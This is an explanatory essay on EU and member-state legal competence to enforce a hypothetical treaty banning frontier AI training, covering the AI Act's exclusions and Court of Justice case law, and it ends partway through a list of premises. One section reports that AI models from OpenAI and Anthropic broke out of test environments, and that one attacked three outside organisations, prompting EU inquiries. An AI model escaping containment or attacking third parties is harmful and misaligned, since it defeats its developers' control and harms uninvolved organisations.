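# European Union and member-state powers to ban frontier AI training under an international treaty

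## What would an AI development treaty ask of Europe, and where does the EU get its powers?

An AI development treaty is an international agreement, so far hypothetical, that would ban training the most capable AI models or allow only one authorised international developer to train them. In training, a developer feeds data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal values until the model can write, code or plan, often using thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Frontier training means training at or above the treaty's capability or computing threshold.

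States have not concluded a treaty banning frontier AI training. If they did, most governments would carry it out by passing a national statute. But 27 European countries belong to the European Union (EU), which can make laws that bind them all only in the fields where they have given it that power. Before a ban could take effect there, it would have to be clear whether the EU, the member states or both had the authority to make it.

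### What the published proposals contain

*Multinational AGI Consortium*, published in October 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is now mainly of historical interest, but it presents the idea in its purest form. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) It proposes a single, highly secure institution, jointly funded by its member states, as the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else but would not restrict narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans. The paper does not go into the legislation that a ban would need, which is much of the difficulty for Europe.

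In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a far more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It does not provide for a joint developer. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at about twenty times the upper threshold, so the ban would start well below today's frontier.

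The draft would also require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and to keep it where monitors can check its use. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so the rule would apply to university departments as well as cloud companies. That matters for Europe, which has many more university departments than frontier developers.

### A model treaty and four test cases

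Arguing about powers is hard without a text to argue over. The model treaty below is therefore an invention. It borrows the single developer from the 2023 paper and the declared clusters from the 2025 draft, and it has four duties:

- **Training ban.** Nobody may carry out frontier training except the joint developer, which the parties own together.
- **Declaration and inspection.** Owners of large computing clusters declare them and open them to international inspectors.
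- **Penalties.** Each party makes breaches punishable under its own law.
- **Armed forces.** The same rules bind armed forces as well as companies.

The exact line stays open here, because the question of who may legislate comes out much the same at 10²⁴ operations as at 10²⁶. (Not entirely the same: a low line catches more bystanders, and a court would ask harder questions about whether so broad a ban was necessary.)

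A single ban in a treaty can turn into several legal problems, depending on who is doing the training and what for. Four invented cases, all on European soil, bring this out:

- **Case A.** A company trains a model to sell.
- **Case B.** A company trains a model that it will use only in-house, for instance to speed up its own research.
- **Case C.** A company trains one model for both the army and commercial customers.
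- **Case D.** A defence ministry trains a model on its own cluster.

For the treaty's purposes, these are the same act. The same number of chips run for the same number of weeks, and any danger from the resulting model does not depend on the owner's business plan. EU law, however, distinguishes between them. The company with a product to sell falls within the single market, the EU's core area of authority. The company that keeps its model to itself puts nothing on any market, at least not directly. The ministry can invoke Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which says that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The company with two kinds of customer falls partly under the single market and partly under the national-security clause. I suspect this would be the most common case, since a general-purpose model is useful to almost everybody.

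### Where the EU's powers come from

Under Articles 4 and 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU may act only within the competences, or areas of legal authority, that its member states have conferred on it. All other competences remain with the member states. This is the principle of conferral. Most of the detail about the EU's competences is in a companion treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

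In practice every EU law, however worthy its aim, needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises it. In 1996 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, advised in Opinion 2/94 that the European Community, then the relevant part of the EU, could not join the European Convention on Human Rights because nothing in the treaties gave it the power to do so. Member-state governments had to amend the treaties, and the new article came into force only in 2009.

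Neither EU treaty mentions artificial intelligence. When the EU passed the AI Act, its general law on AI, in 2024, it relied mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the single market works. A ban on frontier training would also need a legal basis in the treaties, either Article 114 or another provision.

Articles 2 to 6 TFEU set out the types of EU competence. The type behind a treaty article determines how much room member states have to act.

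| Type of competence | Who may act | Examples | Where an AI development treaty might touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Only the EU, unless it empowers the members | Customs union, trade policy towards other countries | Trade in AI chips with non-members |
| Shared | Both, but members generally only so far as the EU has not acted | Internal market, energy, criminal justice | Rules for companies that train models |
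| Research and technological development | Both, side by side | Research programmes | Public laboratories and their funding |
| Supporting | The members; the EU may help but not harmonise their laws | Industry, education | Aid to the AI industry |
| Common foreign and security policy | Both; the EU mostly by unanimity and without passing legislation | Sanctions decisions, positions on arms control | The treaty as a security agreement |

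Shared competence is the default. A member state can legislate in a shared field until the EU does. It then loses the power to legislate on the elements that the EU measure governs, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. Under Protocol 25 to the EU treaties, the rest of the field stays open to member states. How much power they keep over AI therefore depends largely on exactly what an EU law about AI regulates.

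Research is unusual because Article 4(3) TFEU lets the EU run research programmes but does not let this prevent member states from exercising their own competence. Many of the people who train frontier models would call their work research, but it is also the manufacture of a product and, if the treaty's supporters are right about the dangers, a matter of security. Lawmakers can't simply choose among these labels, because the Court of Justice looks at a measure's aim and content and, where there are several aims, normally asks which one predominates. Two bans might therefore forbid the same training runs but need different legal bases, if the stated purpose of one was to keep the single market unified and that of the other was to prevent a catastrophe.

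Two further limits apply even where the EU has competence. Under subsidiarity (Article 5(3) TEU), the EU should act in non-exclusive fields only where the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. A training ban looks like an easy case for EU action, since a developer could otherwise move its work to the country with the weakest law. But a sceptical government could answer that if all 27 states join the treaty, each must already ban the training, and the EU adds little. Proportionality (Article 5(4) TEU) means that EU action may not go further than its aim requires.

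### How an EU ban would become law

If the EU used its internal-market power to write the treaty's training ban into its own law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would draft a proposal and name the legal basis. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, would both have to approve it. The Council can do so by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto.

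The legal basis therefore determines who can block the law. If the same ban were adopted under the common foreign and security policy, a single government could usually block it, and Parliament would have little say.

The lawmakers would also have to choose between a regulation and a directive. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without national legislation. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own laws, which normally means 27 national laws and a deadline that some states miss. A gap in one state would weaken the whole ban, which favours a regulation. A directive may be better suited to the parts of the model treaty that rely on national police and courts, especially the penalties.

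A government that lost the vote could still challenge the law at the Court of Justice within about two months, arguing that the EU had no power to pass it. If the Court agreed, it would annul the law. If the law stood and a member state ignored it, the Commission could take that state to the Court, which can eventually impose fines.

Where a valid EU law and a national law conflict, the EU law prevails. The Court of Justice established this principle, called primacy, in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). National courts routinely accept it, though some constitutional courts hold that it applies only within the powers conferred on the EU, and that they may check whether the EU has exceeded them. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the Court of Justice had overstepped its authority in approving a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. That dispute ended without lasting damage, but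 a training ban on a doubtful legal basis would invite challenges in national courts as well as the Court of Justice, and a developer with billions at stake would have a strong incentive to bring them.

All of this concerns law inside the EU. Who signs the treaty is a separate question. One common arrangement is a mixed agreement, to which both the EU and some or all of its member states are parties.

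### Where European politics stands

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Members of the European Parliament were divided. Sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe, as Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported. That is a good objection to a ban that Europe adopts alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes the countries where those developers work.

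So far they have not joined even the preliminary steps. Five days after the speech, von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries issued a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Of these proposals, the institution comes closest to the machinery of an AI development treaty, but the statement does not propose a ban on training or a joint developer.

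The number of countries had reached 21 when the Dutch government published the text on 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and France were not among them. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline.

Eight of the countries on the Finnish list are EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Together they have a little under two fifths of the EU's population. Adding France would make nine countries with slightly more than half the population, still well short of a qualified majority. Signing a statement is not the same as voting for a law, and governments that stayed away in September might well support a law. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the absent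 member states, and nobody needed to ask whether she had the competence to sign, because the statement has no legal force.

France then gathered its own group of countries and companies behind the Paris call of 9 November, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also undertook to comply, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. No EU institution signed, although the Commission already enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in the EU.

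The wording on verification is also unsettled. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version has the same sentence without the word "verification". The discrepancy is small and may only reflect different drafts, but it matters because the model treaty's second duty is entirely about verification.

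At an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November, where EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, von der Leyen spoke of seven planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for advancing AI models, backed by about 30 billion euros, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Under the model treaty, clusters of that size would be among the first that inspectors visit. European countries have also agreed to set up a public-private laboratory for frontier models, the European Future AI Lab, to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over 1 billion euros and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. If the model treaty came into force, the lab would have to stay below the treaty's threshold or become part of the joint developer.

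The Commission's advisers take a middle position. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, an Ethics Advice Mechanism statement of 16 November, its chief scientific advisers and its ethics group recommended that lower-risk applications move faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments face stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Their distinction mostly concerns how people use a model after it is built, whereas a treaty banning frontier training would apply before then.

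The EU is still looking for a global agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that the EU had renewed its push for an AI pact after the American midterm elections, in the hope that a weakened Donald Trump would be easier to persuade. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that Brussels was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global agreement, during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc noted. The EU's leaders plan to return to the subject in February 2027.

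## Which AI training does the AI Act reach today?

A European training ban might well begin as an amendment to the AI Act. The size of that amendment depends on how much frontier training the Act already covers.

EU lawmakers have amended the Act once, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. It did not change the 2024 wording of the three exclusions that matter most for frontier training, which appears in the marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

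### A law about products

Most of the Act's duties depend on one of three events: placing a model or system on the market, putting a system into service, or using a system. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, as part of a business, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to whoever will use it or for the supplier's own use in the EU.

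A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained network inside it. Under Article 2(1), a company can place either one on the market but can put only a system into service.

Training a model does not by itself trigger the AI Act's duties. As with EU rules on toys and machinery, the duties depend on the product reaching buyers or users. The Act's reach therefore depends mainly on where a model is sold or used, rather than where it is trained. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris has to comply, while one that trains a model in Finland and sells it only in Asia mostly does not. The model treaty would treat the two training runs alike.

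Article 5 of the Act bans outright the marketing, putting into service or use of certain AI systems, for example those that manipulate people into harmful decisions or score citizens on their social behaviour. It does not ban building them. The new ban on non-consensual intimate images comes closest to covering training. A developer may not market a system if its design or training makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not added adequate safeguards. Even there, the offence is marketing the system, and the training only helps to show what the system will do.

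### What the developers of the largest models must do

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a rule of thumb: a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model trained with ten times as much computing does not qualify, because its abilities are narrow. (A treaty with a bare computing threshold would catch both, unless the drafters added an exception.)

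Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may disagree.

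For a training run ten times larger than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, the AI Act requires only that the developer notify the European Commission. The developer doesn't need a licence and can keep training without waiting for a reply.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must also:

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, marketing or use;
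- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The risks include some that worry supporters of a treaty. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. All developers of general-purpose AI models must also document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models.

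Some of these duties are expensive, but a developer that fulfilled them all could lawfully train a model of any size. The chapter sets no limit on computing power or capability, and developers do not need permission for a training run.

The closest thing to a limit on development is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories undertake to "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). A signatory that found its own model too dangerous would therefore have to stop. But each signatory assesses the risks itself, and a developer may decline to sign and show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

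### Whether the duties begin before release

Article 2(8), the development exclusion, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models from the Act until someone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to the exempted activity.

Read alone, the exclusion seems to put training outside the Act, because training is a development activity that comes before release. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On this reading, a network halfway through its training isn't yet a general-purpose model, however large it is.

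Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its marketing and use. A notice can fall due during a training run, which would be odd if the Act did not apply until the run was over. Recitals 114 and 115, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout a model's lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, date that lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In practice, if security duties began only at release, a developer could lawfully leave a model unprotected from theft until then.

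The European Commission's guidelines show how it intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A recital also cannot override an article.

The two sets of provisions can still be reconciled. The duties apply to companies that bring a model to market, but they also cover how those companies made it. A company planning a release would then have to assess risks from the first day of pre-training, because it could not do so afterwards. If it abandoned the model before release, the duties would not apply.

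This is probably the most natural reading, but it gives the Commission an awkward role during the training run. The Commission would be supervising a company under a duty triggered by a release that might never happen. It would also be checking how carefully the company trained the model, with no say over whether the company should train it at all.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use a model themselves before anyone else can. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Some of this internal use is for building the next model. Many supporters of a treaty fear this use most, because each generation could then speed up the next. California's law on frontier AI expressly covers internal use, but the AI Act does not mention it by name. Pistillo calls the Act's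 application to internal use an open question.

The main argument that the Act applies to unreleased systems relies on its definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system for one's "own use". The Act doesn't define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available, and the definition of an AI system doesn't require an outside user. On this reading, a company that gives its engineers in Dublin access to an unreleased assistant has put a system into service. Pistillo finds further support in two provisions that don't depend on a release, one covering organisations in the EU that use AI systems and the other covering systems abroad whose output is used in the EU.

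A developer could object that the engineers are only testing the assistant, which would bring it back under the development exclusion. That argument would be plausible for a week of trials, but much less so if the assistant had spent six months writing a large part of the company's code.

A more serious difficulty is that "own use" belongs to the rules on systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties apply to models that a company places on the market. A company could accept that its in-house assistant is a system in service and still deny that it owes any duties for the model inside. The duties for the system might be light, because helping engineers with research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

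Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that developed it builds it into a system that the company then markets or puts into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Freshfields also lists some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market.

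Whether the exception applies therefore depends largely on what counts as "essential". A model that summarises staff meetings is plainly not essential to the company's products, but one that writes most of the code for the next product may well be. Companies' claim to this exception weakens as they give more work to their unreleased models.

Developers might instead invoke Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's protein-folding model fits easily. A company using a model to speed up AI research could argue that this is science too. But Recital 25 deals separately with product-oriented research, which stays outside the Act only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A general-purpose model is also unlikely to have a sole purpose, and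 the exclusion becomes difficult to claim once the company uses the model for other work, such as marketing.

Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions. On his reading, the Act covers internal use unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research, while research, testing and development before internal use arguably stay outside the Act. This reading is reasonable because it gives each article some effect. But even this fairly broad reading leaves the Act far from a training ban, because the Act first applies to a purely in-house model when employees start to use it, after the training run that the treaty would forbid is over.

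### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

The dispute about testing became practical in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the duties it enforces had applied since August 2025.

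The Commission's first reported use of those powers was to request information from developers it did not name, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described in September. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation.

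Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, recounted that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office had found those documents insufficient. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

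Lawyers objected that the incidents happened during testing, which the Act exempts. The objection has a good basis in the text, because the development exclusion lists "testing" as one of its three activities.

The Commission has at least two possible answers. It could rely on the qualification for real-world testing, since the agents attacked real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. An agent that escapes from a simulation doesn't easily fit that definition, because the developer intended a laboratory test and lost control of it.

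The other, stronger answer is that the Commission could accept that the test was exempt and still use it as evidence of whether the developer met a duty that was not. A developer that sells advanced models in the EU has to assess and reduce their systemic risks, including risks from their development. If one of these models breaks out of its test environment and hacks another company, the developer may have assessed those risks badly. This seems close to the theory the Commission is considering. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

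The theory is strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU, because the development exclusion ends at release. It is harder to defend for a model released later, and hardest for one that was never released.

In the latest news of the inquiries, Stanciuc reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Since August, the Commission has had detailed rules for proceedings that may end in a fine, set out in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A fined company could challenge the penalty in the EU courts, which may then give the first authoritative reading of the development exclusion.

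The Commission will not gain a power to forbid frontier training as such, whichever side wins these cases. If the Commission wins, it will be able to hold developers responsible for what happens in their laboratories, at least when they sell the model involved. If the companies win, the Act will largely not apply to what happens there.

### What the military exclusion leaves out

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity doing so.

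The words "where and in so far" make the exclusion depend on what a system is used for. The Act can cover a system when a hospital uses it but not when an army does. This holds even if the army hasn't altered the system, because the exclusion applies "with or without modification".

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the AI Act's military exemption. Under Recital 24, a provider that markets a system to both military and civilian customers must comply with the Act, though the armed forces remain free to use the system for military purposes. If someone later uses a military system for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the new user must ensure the system complies. Policing and ordinary public security count as civilian purposes.

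The phrase "regardless of the type of entity", by contrast, widens the exclusion, so that a private contractor can benefit from it as a defence ministry can. The Court of Justice has long read security exceptions narrowly, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, without private companies. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion ignores this distinction. Since the Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation, a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

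A decent reply is that the 2020 case was about whether existing EU privacy rules applied when governments made telecoms companies keep customers' data. It did not oblige the EU to regulate every private company that works for an army. If lawmakers may choose not to write rules for military AI, they may presumably say so in Article 2(3).

Recital 24 also bases the choice on the national-security clause in the EU treaties, the operational needs of security work, and the view that public international law is a better framework for weapons and the use of lethal force. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify adds that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice (reported in Besliu 2026, *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*). Those standards might make a weapon more reliable, but they are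 unlikely to limit how capable the model inside it becomes.

For frontier training, the wording of the military exclusion may matter more. It applies to "AI systems", while the later exclusions for scientific research and for development apply to "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. On that assumption, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to defence ministries would still have to meet the duties for general-purpose models, because selling to ministries is a commercial activity on the EU market.

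The drafting history suggests that lawmakers may have left models out of the military exclusion by oversight. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained the exclusion but no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers may not have adjusted the exclusion when they added that chapter during the negotiations. The literal reading also has a strange result, since it would exempt a targeting system but not the model inside it. A government would add that Article 2(3) separately protects its powers over national security, in a sentence that does not mention systems.

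The literal reading is still the stronger one for a commercial supplier, though no court has decided the point. If the Act does cover models, the supplier would still only have to notify the Commission, assess risks and keep the model secure, and could go on training for the army.

### The four test cases

In Case A, a company trains a model to sell. If it sells the model in the EU, it must meet all the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk if the training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the Commission's view, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of pre-training. The Act does not limit how large a model it may train. If the company trains in the EU but sells only elsewhere, the Act imposes almost no duties on it for the training.

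The company in Case B uses its model only internally, to speed up its own research. The development exclusion covers the training run. Once employees start using the model, the company can argue that the model's purpose is purely scientific, or that it serves internal processes that are not essential to any product. Either argument could fail, but if one succeeds, the company may never have to tell the Commission that the model exists, however many operations its training took. For the treaty, this is the most serious gap among the commercial cases, because a model that speeds up AI research could be among the most dangerous.

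Case C, in which one model serves both the army and commercial customers, is the easiest to classify. The model's purpose is not exclusively military, so the developer has to comply with the Act. Because both groups use a model from the same training run, the civilian sales make the developer responsible for the Act's duties for that run, although the army's own use stays outside the Act. Besliu gives an existing example, the Spanish company Indra, whose IndraMind system is meant for critical defence operations and for modernising civilian infrastructure. A developer that wanted to keep its military work away from the AI Office could separate the two product lines, and Vogiatzoglou expects companies that serve both markets to need at least two different systems. If the developer also trained a separate model for the army, whether the Act covered that model would depend on the unsettled difference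 between "systems" and "models".

The Act barely applies to the defence ministry in Case D, which trains a model on its own cluster. A public authority can be a provider, but the ministry isn't supplying anything commercially, and any system it builds for purely military use is excluded. If it later lent the system to the tax office, the Act would apply to that civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that checks at that stage come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers trained the model.

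## Could the EU's internal-market power support a ban on training?

The AI Act lets a developer train a model of any size, so a European training ban would need new legislation. The most likely legal basis for that legislation is Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market power used for most of the AI Act. But a training ban stops companies from making something, and it isn't obvious how that helps a market to work.

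### What the Court of Justice requires

The test for using Article 114 comes mostly from one case about cigarettes. An EU law can rest on the article if national laws differ or are likely to differ, the differences obstruct trade between member states or appreciably distort competition, and the EU law genuinely aims to remedy this.

In 1998 an EU directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged it, and in October 2000 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) annulled all of it. The judges held that Article 114 (then numbered 100a) does not give the EU a general power to regulate the internal market. They reasoned that if any difference between national laws or any abstract risk to trade were enough to justify using the article, courts would have nothing left to check when reviewing its use.

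In the judgment, known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court distinguished between kinds of advertising. Newspapers and magazines cross borders, and national rules on tobacco advertising were getting stricter, so the Court thought that obstacles to the press trade were probable even though none existed yet. The EU could therefore have banned tobacco advertisements in the press. But banning them on parasols and ashtrays in cafés did not help trade in those products. The directive also let member states keep stricter rules, and it contained no clause allowing goods that complied with it to move freely.

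The Court accepted that advertising agencies in permissive countries made more money, but it called the effect on competition remote and indirect, unlike the effect of differences in production costs. It said, however, that a ban on some forms of sponsorship could be justified, because sports events may move from countries that ban tobacco sponsorship to countries that allow it.

The Court said that public health can be a decisive factor in what a law contains once the law meets the conditions for using the internal-market power, so the directive's health aim was not the reason it failed. The EU therefore has considerable room to use this power for laws with another purpose, provided that they also genuinely improve how the internal market works.

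### Bans that survived

Since 2000 the Court has upheld several outright bans under the same power. In 2004 it upheld the ban on selling tobacco for oral use, mainly the Swedish product snus, everywhere in the EU except Sweden. Some member states had already banned it or were about to, so national rules in the tobacco market were diverging. The Court considered that market as a whole and held that harmonisation may include permanently banning a product.

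In May 2016 the Court upheld the ban on cigarettes with flavours such as menthol. It found that national rules already differed and were likely to diverge further, because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty encouraged governments to restrict flavourings but left them wide discretion. On that reasoning, an international commitment can create the divergence that Article 114 requires, so an AI development treaty could too.

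The EU banned the sale of most seal products in response to public anger about how hunters kill seals, and the Court upheld the ban in 2015. The EU objects to how the products are made, not to their safety, and it still lets Inuit communities sell products from their traditional hunts. A ban on selling models trained above the treaty's threshold by anyone except the joint developer would have much the same structure. However, the seal law only closes the European market to most seal products and does not prohibit the hunting itself.

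The firearms case is the closest to AI in its motive. After terrorist attacks, a 2017 directive banned civilians, with some exceptions, from acquiring or possessing certain semi-automatic firearms with large magazines. The Czech government, supported by Hungary and Poland, argued that the directive's only real aim was public security, and that the treaties leave national security to the member states. The CJEU rejected that argument in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). Agence Europe's *CJEU confirms validity of revised directive on firearms* reported that the court also rejected the Czech government's other objections, including the one on proportionality.

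Much of the Court's reasoning depended on the law that the 2017 directive amended, a 1991 directive that opened the market in civilian firearms and already banned some of them. The judges said that lawmakers may adapt an existing internal-market law to new dangers, and that a court must read the amendment together with the law it amends. Otherwise, lawmakers could be forbidden to amend a law but allowed to repeal it and pass a new one that included the same changes.

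This seems to favour an amendment to the AI Act over a separate training law. The Act is an internal-market law, and lawmakers could say they were adapting it to more dangerous models. But the firearms amendment tightened existing rules on acquisition and possession, whereas the AI Act expressly excludes most development before release. A court could easily see a training ban as extending the Act to something new. Hungary warned in the firearms case that lawmakers might use amendments to get around the limits of EU power, and that warning would have more force here.

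### Training is an activity

Snus, menthol cigarettes, seal products and firearms are all traded goods, but training is an activity that a company often carries out in its own buildings, and a ban would apply before any product existed. No ruling of the Court settles whether Article 114 allows such a ban, though EU legislation contains some fairly close parallels.

The nearest precedent is probably in the EU's cosmetics rules. Since 2013 the EU has fully banned the sale of cosmetics that companies tested on animals to meet those rules, and it also bans such tests inside the EU. Like a training run, an animal test is a step in developing a product, and the testing ban applies even if the product is never sold. France challenged the ban on testing and marketing, but in 2005 the Court of Justice dismissed the case on a procedural point without deciding whether the ban was valid. The ban covers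 only tests done for the cosmetics rules, and EU chemicals law may still require a similar test on the same ingredient. A training ban that applied regardless of the model's purpose would therefore go further.

Regulation 2019/1148, on chemicals that people can turn into explosives, also restricts more than sale. It bars members of the public from possessing or using strong hydrogen peroxide and certain other substances, unless they have a licence where national law allows one. Lawmakers adopted it under Article 114, although its purpose is plainly to stop bombings. So the internal-market power has supported a ban on what people do at home with something they already own. But the regulation leaves businesses and professional users free to work with the chemicals and guarantees trade in products that comply, whereas a training ban would fall mainly on companies.

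In 1990 the EU put laboratory work on genetically modified microbes under its environment power and put the release of modified organisms, including their sale, under its internal-market power. This is a strong example for opponents of a training ban, because training resembles the laboratory work. But the division was not quite between activities and products, because the directive on release also covered experimental field trials, in which nobody sells anything.

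All three comparisons also carry limited weight because they rely on lawmakers' earlier choices, while the Court decides a law's legal basis from that law's own aim and content. *Titanium Dioxide* (1991) may help supporters of a ban more. The case concerned a directive that restricted how factories making a white pigment disposed of their waste, and prohibited some dumping altogether. The directive regulated the production process rather than the pigment itself. The Court still held that it belonged under the internal-market power, because different national waste rules gave factories different costs and so distorted competition. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court used the same directive to illustrate an appreciable distortion.

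Two years after *Titanium Dioxide*, the Court read the internal-market power more narrowly. It placed a general law on waste under the environment power because the law affected the market only incidentally. A training ban based on the internal-market power would therefore need a convincing account of competition between AI developers, not just a few sentences about the single market in its preamble.

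### The case for a training ban, step by step

The argument for using Article 114 has five premises:

1. National laws on frontier training differ, or probably will.
2. The differences obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition.
3. An EU ban would genuinely remedy this.
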